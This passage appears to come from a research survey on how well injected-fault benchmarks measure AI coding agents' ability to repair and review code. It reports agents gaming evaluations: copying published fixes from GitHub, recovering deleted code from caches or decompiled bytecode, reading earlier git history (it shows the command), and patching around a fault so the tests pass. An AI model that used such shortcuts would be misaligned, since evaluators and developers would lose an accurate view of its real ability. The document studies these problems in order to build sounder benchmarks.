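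OpenAI also had engineers audit 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed. They judged at least 59.4% of these (about 82) defective, mostly because the tests require something the problem report omits, such as a particular function name. An agent that failed all 82 would score at most 84% on the benchmark. Qwen3.8-Flash scored 97% in the SWE-at-Scale experiments, so it failed about 15 tasks and must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Some of these tasks may be more solvable than the engineers thought, but a model that has memorized the fix can also guess an unstated function name more easily.

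An agent may also look up the fix during the test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much familiarity helps. People first showed a model each problem report piece by piece, without any code, and checked its answers for details it hadn't yet been shown. Every model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the actual fix or tests on more than 18%.

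The researchers then disguised the projects without changing what the code does. They reworded the problem reports, renamed files, classes and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the fault. For example, the class `QuerySet` in a well-known web framework might become `LedgerSuite`. Scores on the full benchmark fell by 11 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 8 for GPT-5.1 and 6 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Renaming caused most of the drop, and rewording the reports caused almost none.

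Odd names could make any project harder to navigate, so the researchers repeated the experiment on 110 real tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model resolved 17.3% of them both with and without the disguise. This supports the view that the disguise removes familiarity without adding difficulty, but 17.3% is only 19 tasks. If the number had fallen by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have resolved about five fewer tasks, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

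Earlier evidence supports this. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading models reproduced SWE-bench fixes far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that, in the same study, models could identify the path of the relevant file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% elsewhere. The second figure shows that a model can often guess a file's name without having seen the task. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic now screens SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorization and excludes suspicious ones from its headline scores.

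Disguising the projects lowered scores by about as much as the smallest gaps in the SWE-at-Scale table. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 6 points when the projects were disguised, while it scored 12 to 59 points lower on injected faults than on SWE-bench Verified. A model may still recognize a disguised problem, so the disguise probably doesn't remove all the benefit of having seen a fix. Even so, contamination alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points.

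### Reports, size and filters

If problem reports for injected faults were vaguer than real ones, agents would find the faults harder for a reason unrelated to the faults themselves. In the comparison by Sonwane and colleagues, reports in SWE-bench Verified averaged 448 tokens, against 265 to 333 in the other four datasets. But length isn't the same as usefulness. Yang and colleagues gave a strong model 600 reversed pull requests with four kinds of report and counted its successful repairs:

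| What the agent received | Successful repairs |
|---|---|
| A fixed template | 259 |
| The developers' original report | 319 |
| A report written by a model | 328 |
| A failing test and its output | 390 |

Vague reports make repair harder, as the template shows, but the model-written reports worked about as well as the originals. SWE-at-Scale uses the same method to write its reports, so vagueness probably explains little of its difficulty. It may explain more when a fault breaks several things, because the model writing the report is given only one failing test. For example, a fault that disrupts both cancellations and receipts on the booking site may come with a report that mentions only receipts.

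The size of a fault explains less of its difficulty than one might expect. Faults from SWE-at-Scale and SWE-at-Scale+ change almost the same number of lines on average, yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash resolved 48% of the first set and 33% of the second. Faults in both sets change only about four more lines than SWE-bench Verified fixes do, which seems too little to account for a drop of more than 40 points. FeatAdd patches are many times longer than any of these, but FeatAdd was still easier for the models than SWE-at-Scale.

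An injected fault must break an existing test, which should make repair easier because the agent can often run that test. On SWE-bench Verified, the tests used to judge a repair are hidden from the agent because the developers added them with their fix. If injected faults are still harder to fix, some other factor must outweigh this advantage.

Other filters have the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues removed trivial faults by hand, such as a function whose body had become only `return None`. For SWE-bench Verified, engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks and rejected those with unclear reports or unfair tests, which left 500. That screening probably removed many tasks that agents would have failed. The comparison therefore leaves out the easiest injected faults and probably many of the hardest real ones.

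### Why harder does not mean more valid

Researchers often present low scores as a strength of a benchmark. In *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) had a model inject bugs into 12,629 Python programs and found that 13 open-weight models scored lower on them than on existing benchmarks. They conclude that the new bugs expose failures that other tests may hide. That may be true, but the scores could equally be low because the injected bugs are hard in ways that real bugs aren't.

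Making a task harder doesn't necessarily make it a better measure. Suppose someone changes the 14 in the booking site's cancellation rule to 10, deletes every mention of the 14-day limit from the documentation, and hides the tests. Agents receive a bug report that customers can cancel too late. They can find the right line within seconds but have no way to know the correct number, so they will all fail, whatever their skill.

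Benchmarks of real faults have the same problem, as OpenAI's audit showed. Dan and colleagues spent 404 hours of engineers' time checking SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, and repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. In 141 of these, the main defect was that the tests required something the instructions didn't state. The engineers accepted a repaired instruction only if a colleague who hadn't seen the original task could write a passing solution from the text alone. On the cleaned set, the best agent resolves 99.4% of tasks. The same check would be valuable for injected faults, because the usual filter establishes only that the original code passes the tests, not that anyone could work out the repair from the report.

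Injected faults can match the average difficulty of real faults and still fail to show which agents are better. If agents resolve half of the real faults in a company's code, a benchmark with 50 trivial faults and 50 impossible ones would match that average, but every agent would score 50%.

Harder faults are also not necessarily better training data. Yang and colleagues used a model trained on human judgements to rate the difficulty of SWE-smith tasks. A strong model resolved 59% of the tasks rated easy, 41% of those rated medium and 17% of those rated hard. They then trained a smaller model separately on 500 successful repairs from each of four difficulty levels. The resulting models scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2% on SWE-bench Verified, from the easiest level to the hardest, with no clear trend.

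Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) found in *BuggyMLE* that a mix of difficulties may matter more. They injected bugs into machine learning projects and trained a small model on fixing them. The model initially resolved 24% of SWE-bench Lite. Training on both easy and hard projects raised this to 33%, while training only on hard ones lowered it to 22% and only on easy ones to 17%. The mixture also supplied several times as many worked examples, so the larger number of examples may explain part of the gain.

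### Whether four models keep their order

A benchmark can be much too hard and still rank agents correctly. The four models in the SWE-at-Scale table make six pairs, which allows a small check of this using Kendall's tau, the rank correlation that Luo and colleagues applied to testing techniques.

On SWE-bench Verified the order is Qwen, GLM, DeepSeek, GPT. On the bugs that DeepSeek-V4-Flash inserted on request, it is DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, GPT. DeepSeek has moved ahead of two models, so two pairs disagree and four agree, and tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Here are the results for all nine injected sets, counting a tie as neither agreement nor disagreement:

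| Injected sets | Order of the models | Tau with SWE-bench Verified | Tau with DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sets of bugs on request, functions rewritten by DeepSeek and by GPT, SWE-at-Scale | DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, GPT | 0.33 | 0 |
| Functions rewritten by Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, GPT | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| FeatAdd | Qwen and GLM tied, DeepSeek, GPT | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| SWE-at-Scale+ | Qwen, GLM, DeepSeek, GPT | 1 | 0.67 |

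Models score lowest on SWE-at-Scale+, and their ranking there is exactly the same as on SWE-bench Verified. Scores on the bugs that models inserted on request are closer to those on real tasks, at least for DeepSeek and GPT, but the ranking is different. So a set whose scores are closer to those on real tasks can still be worse for ranking models.

A comparison of four models can only illustrate the calculation. GPT-5.4-mini comes last on every set, which fixes the order of three of the six pairs, so tau could hardly have been negative. If the other three models were in random order, SWE-at-Scale+ would still match the SWE-bench Verified ranking one time in six. Those three score within four points of each other on SWE-at-Scale+, and a difference of about ten tasks in 470 could swap two adjacent models. The two reference sets also rank Qwen and GLM in opposite orders, which gives a tau of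 0.67 between them, so an injected set can't agree perfectly with both.

In the worked example, DeepSeek leads GLM by 22 points on the bugs inserted on request, which is too large a gap to dismiss as noise. DeepSeek also leads on the bugs made by the other two models, so its lead doesn't come from repairing its own. GPT-5.4-mini does seem to have an advantage on its own bugs. It resolved 56% of the bugs it had inserted but only 36% and 40% of those from the other models, even though Chen and colleagues never let a model work from a problem report it had written. An evaluator who uses one model to make the faults should probably leave that model out of the ranking.

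### Turning the difficulty up

Breakpoint's difficulty controls include the length of the affected function and its position in the program. For position, Hariharan and colleagues use harmonic centrality, which is high when many functions call the affected one directly or through a short chain:

```text
H(f) = sum of 1 / dist(g, f) over all other functions g that can reach f
```

Here dist(g, f) is the number of calls on the shortest path from g to f. If `cancel_booking` calls `can_cancel`, and two web pages call `cancel_booking`, then `can_cancel` has a centrality of 1 + 1/2 + 1/2, or 2.

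Both length and centrality predicted failure when the agent knew which function to restore. An increase of one standard deviation in length cut the odds of success by about 55%, and the same increase in centrality cut them by about 20%. An agent that would otherwise succeed half the time would succeed 31% of the time with the increase in length, or 44% with the increase in centrality. But the two measures overlap, and adding centrality to a model based on length alone raised its McFadden R² only from 0.216 to 0.221. McFadden R² measures how much a model improves on always predicting the average success rate.

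Neither measure clearly explained success when the agent had to find the corrupted function itself, which is closer to ordinary debugging. Finding it was often the main obstacle. Once the models had found a corrupted function, they repaired it 59% to 92% of the time. The budget also affected which faults were hard. With four times as many tool calls and submissions, OpenAI's o4-mini solved more tasks of both kinds, but it improved more on central functions than on long ones.

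Corrupting several functions at once lowered scores the most, partly because the agent had more faults to repair. An agent that repairs single faults 60% of the time would repair all four of a set of unrelated faults only 13% of the time. A lower score therefore doesn't show that the agent has trouble understanding how the parts of a system interact, which is what Hariharan and colleagues wanted to measure.

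Wu and colleagues used the same kind of control on much newer models, with 22 machine learning projects, each in four versions containing about 1, 5, 10 and 50 bugs. The best score fell from 95% with one bug to 9% with about 50. Claude Opus 5.5 fully repaired 95% of the projects with one bug and 14% of those with ten. If it had repaired each of the ten bugs independently at its one-bug rate, it would have fully repaired 63% of the ten-bug projects, so having more chances to fail explains only part of this drop.

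The rest probably depends on what the agent can observe. On the ten-bug projects, Claude Opus 5.5's repairs restored the program to 92% of its original performance on average, but often left individual bugs in place. Once the program performs well again, an agent has little evidence that something is still wrong. Wu and colleagues found that the visibility of a bug's symptoms mattered most to how hard it was to repair. They also had a model rate each bug's realism, and agents repaired the most realistic ones least often. Many of these were plausible but poor design choices that cause no error message.

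They also combined ten features of the code's structure, such as the number of files, the depth of dependencies and the size of the repair, into an index to predict difficulty. Fitted to eight public benchmarks, the index accounted for 95% of the variation in average resolve rate, and the size of the repair carried the most weight. Eight benchmarks are very few for a formula with four fitted parameters, but its predictions for a benchmark left out of the fitting were off by only about five points on average. On their own versions with more and more bugs, resolve rates fall along roughly the same line as the index rises. This is some evidence that adding bugs imitates whatever makes one benchmark harder than another, but it doesn't show which faults within a benchmark are hard.

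The Auckland fault would rate as easy on most of these measures, because `can_cancel` has a single line of code and few callers, and the repair is short. The fault is hard because the failure has to be traced back to another file, so a better control would vary the distance between symptom and cause. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) does this for faults in data pipelines, where a stale exchange rate may surface several steps later as a wrong revenue figure. *WitnessGym* (2026) instead keeps the injected bug and makes the surrounding program more complicated, and agents then find it harder to construct an input that exposes the bug.

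An evaluator could check whether any of these controls tracks real difficulty by measuring function length, centrality and distance from symptom to cause for a few hundred recent real faults, then testing whether these measures predict an agent's success as they do on injected faults. If distance matters for real faults and length hardly does, then making a benchmark harder by breaking longer functions also makes it less representative of ordinary work.

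## Whether a passing patch shows that the agent repaired the fault

When an agent's patch passes the tests, a benchmark counts it as a repair, and readers usually infer that the agent found the fault and corrected it. This assumes that the agent worked from the faulty code, that it figured out the fix itself instead of finding it somewhere, and that code which passes the tests is correct.

On the booking site, an agent could change `> 14` back to `>= 14` by following the failing test to the comparison and noticing that it leaves out day 14. It could also ignore the comparison, read the description "True if at least 14 days remain before the start", and write a new function from that. Or it could look up last week's version of the line. All three methods can produce the same patch, so no test can show which one the agent used.

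### Writing the code afresh

In *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?*, Zhu and Ranawat (2026) tested how much a repair score depends on the faulty code. They used register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how a chip's stored values change from one clock cycle to the next. They collected 274 designs that models had written from a specification and that compiled but failed their tests. Six models then attempted each task with the faulty code alone, with the code and the specification, and with the specification alone. The table shows the percentage of correct designs.

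| Model | Faulty code only | Code and specification | Specification only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.3 | 81.5 | 76.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3 | 71.6 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.6 | 51.5 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.3 | 46.5 | 38.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.0 | 39.1 | 41.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5 | 51.6 | 70.0 |

GPT-5.5 scored 81.5% when given the specification and the faulty code, which is the score an ordinary repair benchmark would report, but it still scored 76.9% with the specification alone. Three of the six models did at least as well without the code. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 18 points lower with the code than without it, perhaps because it kept parts of a design that was wrong throughout.

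Similar scores in the last two columns don't prove that a model ignored the faulty code. If it solves 80 of 100 tasks with the code and 77 without, it may have solved as few as 57 both ways. Even on those tasks, it may have repaired the code when it was given the code and written a new design when it wasn't. Zhu and Ranawat therefore conclude only that a correct result can't show whether the model repaired the code or wrote a new design. The small differences may also be noise, since the 274 failures come from only 112 design tasks and the models mostly had one attempt at each.

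The first column is some evidence that models can repair faults. GPT-5.5 succeeded 57% of the time without a specification, even though it had to infer the intended behaviour from the faulty code unless it recognized the design.

Another approach is to examine the edit itself, as *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) does for short Python programs into which models had inserted one to four single-line bugs. Apart from a small tolerance for extra lines, its two measures are:

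```text
edit precision = lines needed for the bugs the model fixed / lines the model edited
bug recall     = bugs the model fixed / bugs in the program
```

To decide whether the model fixed a particular bug, the evaluator takes the model's edit for that bug, adds the correct repairs for all the others, and reruns the tests. A model that rewrites 20 lines to repair one faulty line has a recall of 100% and a precision of about 5%.

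The models were prompted to edit as little as possible. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking had the highest pass rate of nine models, at 79%, but its precision was 45%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pass rate of 76% and a precision of 72%. A gap between pass rate and precision persists in some newer models. On a set with longer bugs, GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 84% and a precision of 61%, while Claude Opus 4.7 had a pass rate of 76% and a precision of 78%.

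The paper attributes low precision to models regenerating the program, but its inspection of patches suggests that the unnecessary edits are usually smaller. In a sample of patches that passed the tests but contained unnecessary edits, 67% of the edits changed blocks that were already correct, and only 8% regenerated the whole solution.

Rewriting a function is a legitimate way to repair it, and a user may not care how the agent got the site working. But rewriting works only when the agent can tell from a description what the code should do. An agent that rewrites `can_cancel` from its description will repair the `> 14` mutant. Rewriting fails on the Auckland fault, because the description doesn't mention time zones and `storage.py` has already discarded the venue's time zone. An agent that relies on rewriting would therefore score better on mutants than on real faults like this one.

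The 274 hardware faults were not injected, so regeneration is a problem for any repair benchmark with a complete specification, even without injection. Injection can make the problem worse because the evaluator usually breaks the code but leaves the documentation intact, whereas in ordinary development the documentation may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Some injection methods even require regeneration. Wei and colleagues point out that when the fault is deleted code, the agent essentially has to reconstruct that code from scratch.

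Code with an injected fault used to work, so an agent can restore it by recalling or retrieving the original. `can_cancel`, for example, was correct until somebody changed it. This problem is peculiar to injection. The faulty hardware designs don't have it, because the models that wrote them never had a correct version.

### Recalling or retrieving the original

It is hard to observe whether a model remembers code from its training. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* includes one of the closer tests. Models rewrote the correct solutions to look different but behave the same, then inserted bugs into the rewritten versions. If the models under test had been restoring memorized code, the rewriting should have lowered their scores. On a sample of 500 tasks, the average pass rate was 76.2% with the original solutions, 76.4% when the same model rewrote the solutions and inserted the bugs, and 74.8%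 when different models did.

Remembering the original code therefore seems to matter little for these short programs, although a model's rewrite may also be easier to understand, which could hide some of the drop in performance. Memory may matter more for popular packages, since models did worse on SWE-bench Verified's real faults after Chen and colleagues disguised the projects. Applying the same disguise to SWE-smith's injected faults would show more directly whether models remember the original lines.

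Retrieval is easier to detect because it leaves a record of commands. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, trained its model Composer 2.5 partly on tasks in which an agent had deleted a feature from a project and the model had to restore it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two unexpected shortcuts. In one, the model found a leftover type-checking cache, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In the other, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct the interface of a third-party library.

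This evidence is direct, but it consists of two anecdotes and doesn't show how often such things happen. Evidence on how often agents retrieve answers comes mostly from real faults. For example, Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful repairs on SWE-bench Pro copied a known fix. Injected faults have no published fix, so such figures don't apply directly to them.

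The answer to an injected fault is also in a different place. The fix for a real fault appears in the project's history after the faulty version, while the correct code for an injected fault appears before it. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, a report on training a small coding agent, use this distinction to judge whether the agent cheated on real faults. They treat reading a later fix as a leak, and reading earlier versions as ordinary debugging, even if the old code resembles the fix. For an injected fault, this rule would permit the very command that reveals the answer:

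```text
git show HEAD~1:rules.py
```

If the evaluator added the fault to the project's existing history, this prints `rules.py` as it was just before the fault, with `>= 14` in place.

In ordinary software development, restoring an earlier version can be a good repair. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that inspected the change suspected of causing a failure and restored the code that the change had deleted. Removing the version history therefore takes away a tool that developers use, but that tool helps only when an earlier version was correct. The booking site has mishandled Auckland since its database was created, so no earlier version contains the repair. An evaluator who wants to predict how agents handle faults like this one has good reason to remove the history.

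Wei and colleagues remove the project's history by deleting its Git directory and creating a new one with a single commit. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RepoClean*, do the same for a benchmark that breaks projects by restoring code that developers had deleted. They also give all the files the same timestamp, since the dates could reveal which files the evaluator had changed. In addition, they hide the final tests and prevent downloads.

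*Code Isn't Memory* (2026) explains that deleting only the names of branches and tags does not hide later commits from an agent, which can still read a commit by its identifier until Git purges it. The researchers purged the later commits and checked that none remained, but they kept the earlier history. An audit of 386 runs found five in which the agent had read an old change to a file that the real fix also modified.

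Published packages are another source of the original code. Jain's stricter test environment blocks internet access but lets the agent install dependencies from approved package registries. If the test used an injected fault, the agent could download the project's own latest release and copy the correct function. The evaluator would have to block that package and remove any installed copy and any compiled files that predate the fault.

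Leaks can also change which agent scores higher, because some agents exploit them more than others. When Jain sealed the history and restricted the internet on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, while Composer 2.5 lost almost 21. A model may not use a leak if it never learned to. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that a model trained with restrictions on Git did slightly worse when the researchers lifted those restrictions.

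### When the tests give the wrong verdict

Even if the agent worked only from the faulty code, the oracle can reject a good patch or accept a bad one. Zhu and Ranawat found the first error in a separate experiment on 79 injected hardware mutants. GPT-5.5 tried to repair each mutant twice, once with only a diagnostic message from a software tool and once with the specification as well. The researchers compared each repaired design with the correct one in a 200-cycle simulation and by formal equivalence checking, which tries to prove that the two always behave alike under stated conditions.

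| Scoring method | Passed with diagnostic only | Passed with diagnostic and specification | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, all 200 cycles | 60 | 51 | −11.4 points |
| Simulation, first cycle skipped | 72 | 78 | +7.6 points |
| Formal equivalence check | 71 | 78 | +8.9 points |

The specification made GPT-5.5 worse at repair when patches were judged on the full simulation, but better when the first cycle was skipped. A chip's stored values may be undefined until a reset signal sets them, so two correct designs can differ briefly at the start.

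The formal check proved that 39 of the patches that failed the full simulation were equivalent to the correct design. Of these, 27 came from attempts with a specification and 12 from attempts without one. Perhaps the specification led GPT-5.5 to rewrite more of the design, so that it started from different values, but the experiment doesn't test this. Because the simulation wrongly failed more patches from the attempts with a specification, it changed which condition looked better. The same could happen when comparing two agents if one rewrites more code than the other.

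In software, researchers worry more about tests that accept bad patches. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, examined 112 real faults, mostly security-related, in C, C++, Go and Rust projects. They checked each patch with an input that had triggered the fault, the project's existing tests, and the tests developers added with their own fix.

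Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the original failure in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches failed the tests that the developers added. The existing tests did little to expose these failures, since 95% of all the model's patches passed them.

Le and colleagues illustrate the problem with a crash in PHP's `range` function, which builds a list of numbers and can receive a mixture of numbers and text. One possible patch stops the crash by rejecting mixed inputs. It passes the existing tests but wrongly rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, an error that the developers' test catches. However, a patch that fails such a test isn't always wrong. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that developers' tests sometimes require details that the problem report never mentioned.

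The 33% figure probably overstates the problem for injected faults. A crash check shows only whether the program still crashes, while the tests that detect an injected fault usually specify what the original code should do. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* estimates that its tests wrongly accept patches only 1.85% of the time. However, its programs are mostly short and come with tests written for grading. Tests in large projects probably leave more behavior unchecked.

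Injection helps here because the evaluator has a working original to compare with the patch. For the booking site, a script could run the original and repaired versions of `can_cancel` with every number of days from 0 to 60 and flag any difference. This would expose a patch that makes an exception for the one booking in the failing test. The evaluator still has to decide which differences matter, as the hardware simulation showed.

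Scoring software can also reject a correct patch when the agent has edited a test file that the developers' fix also changed. Le and colleagues describe an agent that repaired a fault correctly and improved a test in such a file. The evaluator then couldn't add the developers' tests and recorded a failure. Such clashes could affect up to about 32% of cases in a run. Restoring the test files before scoring prevents this, and also stops an agent from passing by weakening the tests.

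### What each control can rule out

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Specification-only baseline | That writing new code explains most of the score, if the baseline is low | How the agent succeeded, if the baseline is high |
| Credit only for changing the corrupted function | Workarounds elsewhere in the program | Rewriting or recalling that function |
| History, old copies and internet access removed | Retrieving the original | Recalling it from training |
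| Hidden tests | Tailoring a patch to the tests that judge it | Errors that the hidden tests also miss |
| Separate scores for locating and fixing | Mistaking a failure to find the fault for an inability to repair it | Whether the agent diagnosed the fault or just edited widely |
| Edit precision | Wholesale rewriting | Recalling the exact line |

An evaluator can build a specification-only baseline for software by deleting the body of the corrupted function and keeping its name, description and problem report. An agent would probably write `can_cancel` correctly from its description nearly every time, so repairing the `> 14` mutant would be weak evidence of debugging skill, although the agent would still have to find the function in the mutant task.

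In Breakpoint's corruption tasks, Hariharan and colleagues count a patch as a failure if it doesn't change the corrupted function, even if it passes every test. Suppose an agent leaves `> 14` alone and makes the cancellation page pass yesterday's date to `can_cancel`. The earlier date offsets the function's one-day error, so the page now accepts exactly the right customers, but any other page that calls the function still gets the wrong answer. Breakpoint's rule rejects this workaround even if the tests cover only the cancellation page. The rule is harder to apply to the Auckland fault, which has no single corrupted function.

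Le and colleagues' results also show why it helps to judge patches with tests the agent can't see. For 62 Go faults, they compared agents that received a short program triggering the fault with agents that didn't. Access to the program raised the share of patches that passed when checked with that program from 69% to 95%, but the share that passed the developers' hidden tests rose only from 42% to 48%.

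Separate scores for locating and fixing faults can distinguish agents with the same resolve rate. Suppose one agent finds 50 of 100 faults and repairs 45 of them, while another finds 90 and also repairs 45. Both resolve 45%, but the first fails mostly at locating faults and the second at repairing them. Hariharan and colleagues report both scores, counting a fault as located if the agent identifies at least one corrupted function. An agent could score well on that measure by changing many functions, so it is useful to report edit precision as well.

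Yuan and colleagues tested how much having to search for obsolete code affected agents' results by telling them which files contained it. With this help, GPT-6.1 Sol resolved 11 of 40 tasks instead of 6, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resolved 7 instead of 8. Finding the files seems to have been a large part of the difficulty for GPT-6.1 Sol but not for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, though the sample is small. They also recorded how much of the obsolete code each agent removed. GPT-6 Astra removed 76% of it on average but fully resolved only 23% of the 200 tasks in the main set, so its resolve rate alone leaves out a lot of partial success.

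Agents can also achieve a high resolve rate with little searching. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *REPOMIRAGE* that GPT-5 had inspected only one file in 54% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it resolved. When they spread relevant information across more files and added decoys, without changing what the programs did, the average resolve rate of eight models fell from 67% to 50%. Some of the fall may be due to odd code that would slow down anyone, but the result suggests that agents often succeed because the relevant code is easy to find.

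These controls matter most for the claim that an agent has improved. If the training reward depends only on passing tests, training strengthens whatever method passes them, even if it doesn't involve finding the fault. Cursor noticed that its model's workarounds became more sophisticated as the model grew more capable. To check whether an agent has become better at debugging, a developer can run the specification-only baseline before and after training. If the agent's scores with and without the faulty code rise by about the same amount, it has probably become better at writing code instead.

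## Whether reviewers who catch injected faults also catch real ones

A reviewer, unlike a repair agent, gets no failing test or complaint, and the code it reviews may be correct. On the booking site, a reviewer can find the `> 14` mutant from the description of `can_cancel`, but not the Auckland fault. A reviewer could therefore catch nearly every mutant and still miss many real faults.

Since objecting more often raises any catch rate, a fair comparison of the two has to hold the reviewer's general suspicion fixed. (It also has to keep to accidental faults and their stand-ins, since code that someone writes to deceive a reviewer is a different problem.)

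### Two faults in the same design

RTLReviewBench, the hardware review benchmark, includes a comparison of injected and real faults. For each of 42 designs in the benchmark, Mahmud had three modules: a correct one, a model's failed attempt to write the design, and a mutant with one small change to the correct version. Twelve models reviewed the modules one at a time, with the specification but no tools. They reviewed the correct modules twice, once alongside the failed attempts and once alongside the mutants.

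| | With real faults | With mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty modules that reviewers missed | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Correct modules that reviewers flagged | 111 of 504 (22.0%) | 104 of 504 (20.6%) |

Reviewers missed real faults about three times as often as they missed mutants. They flagged fault-free modules about equally often in both cases, so a change in how readily they flagged code doesn't explain the difference.

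Mahmud suggests that a mutant such as a flipped comparison changes a single visible token, whereas a model's mistake sits within code that the model generated to look right. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, and memorization could also make mutants easier to catch. All 42 designs come from VerilogEval, a public collection whose correct solutions may be in the models' training data. A reviewer that remembers a solution would notice one changed operator in it, while a model's failed attempt may look nothing like the solution.

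The miss rate also varied with the kind of mutant. In the full set of 50 mutants, six of the ten misses came from mutants that swap the two outcomes of a conditional expression. Reviewers missed 5% of these, close to the rate for real faults, and less than 1% of the others. With only six misses, this could be luck, but it suggests that a different mix of mutation operators could have made the gap between injected and real faults much smaller or larger.

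The overall difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but that calculation treats all 504 pairs of verdicts as independent. They come from only 42 designs, and several models can miss the same difficult bug. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest reviewer, missed nine real faults and four mutants. The other eleven models missed 19 real faults and five mutants, so the gap doesn't depend on Llama. Ten of the twelve models missed fewer mutants than real faults, one missed the same number, and one missed more.

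The experiment is evidence against the level claim, at least for mutants like these, but it provides much less evidence about ranking. Apart from Llama, no model missed more than three real faults or more than one mutant, which is too few to rank them. By overall accuracy, the models rank almost identically with real faults and with mutants. Of the 66 pairs of models, 59 are in the same order and four are in opposite orders, for a Kendall's tau of 0.83. But most errors were false alarms on the correct modules, which are the same in both sets, so the rankings would agree closely even if skill at catching mutants were unrelated to skill at catching real faults.

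The setting is also easy. The benchmark's modules are 6 to 134 lines long, and each comes with a specification. On the main set of 114 designs, eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the faults. Reviewers of a large software change often have to work out what the code should do before they can judge it. The gap between mutants and real faults could be far wider in such reviews, and an experiment with miss rates this low can't rule that out. The real faults come from Qwen2.5-Coder models, which are now fairly old, and a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

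### Faults that weren't there

RTLReviewBench originally had 120 designs. Mahmud inspected the faulty modules that differed from the correct version on only a few simulated outputs, and found six that were functionally equivalent to the correct version. These six failed the tests because of how the simulator handles explicit delays or the first instant of a run. A reviewer that rightly called one of them correct was scored as having missed a fault.

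These six modules, 5% of the faulty ones, accounted for 59 of the 118 misses. Removing them cut the average miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%. They had also made most models seem to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code generator, but all of those misses came from three modules with explicit delays.

The audit also affects the comparison with mutants, because two of the six designs had a mutant too. If Mahmud had kept those two designs and all twelve models had correctly accepted both modules, the count of missed real faults would have risen from 28 to 52, and the gap between real faults and mutants would have more than doubled.

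The opposite mistake also occurred, with one module labeled correct even though it contradicts a table in its specification. All twelve models rejected the module, and the benchmark still counts those verdicts as false alarms.

A mutant can also behave the same as the original program, but an evaluator knows exactly what changed and can check that one place. With a real fault, the evaluator often knows only that a test failed. Real faults may therefore seem harder to catch partly because some are mislabeled, and a comparison that checks the labels for only one kind of fault will be biased.

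### Bugs chosen to evade a critic

The rules that generate mutants aren't based on what reviewers find difficult. People who insert bugs by hand can deliberately choose difficult ones, and the bias may then be in the opposite direction. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example from OpenAI, where researchers needed difficult bugs to train and test CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that writes critiques of code.

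Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers to programming questions and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They also had to confirm that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not enforce this strictly. For comparison, the researchers collected natural bugs from ChatGPT answers that a human rater had marked down for a clear problem.

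The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the real ones. They were also harder for people to catch, which is the reverse of the hardware result.

Selection affected both sets of bugs. The contractors favoured bugs that a critic sometimes missed, while a natural bug entered the comparison only if a person had already caught it. McAleese and colleagues point this out. The result doesn't show that inserted bugs are harder to catch than all the natural bugs in ChatGPT's answers, because the comparison leaves out natural bugs raters overlooked.

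Natural bugs found by tests rather than people can be very hard to spot. In a separate experiment, the researchers sampled many ChatGPT solutions to difficult programming-contest problems and used tests to pick one that passed and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to identify the correct solution without running either. Comments from an early critic did not significantly help them, even though nobody had designed the bugs to evade it.

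On both main sets, raters preferred the model's critiques to those written by contractors, more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% of the time for natural ones. The model's advantage over people therefore looks larger on inserted bugs. Raters compared whole critiques, so these figures reflect clarity and thoroughness as well as whether the critique mentions the bug.

CriticGPT also provides some evidence on the improvement claim, because most of its training examples contained inserted bugs. Its advantage over ChatGPT was greater on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On natural bugs, the basic version of CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. The researchers attribute this to its smaller training budget and to its greater caution, which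 also made its comments more accurate.

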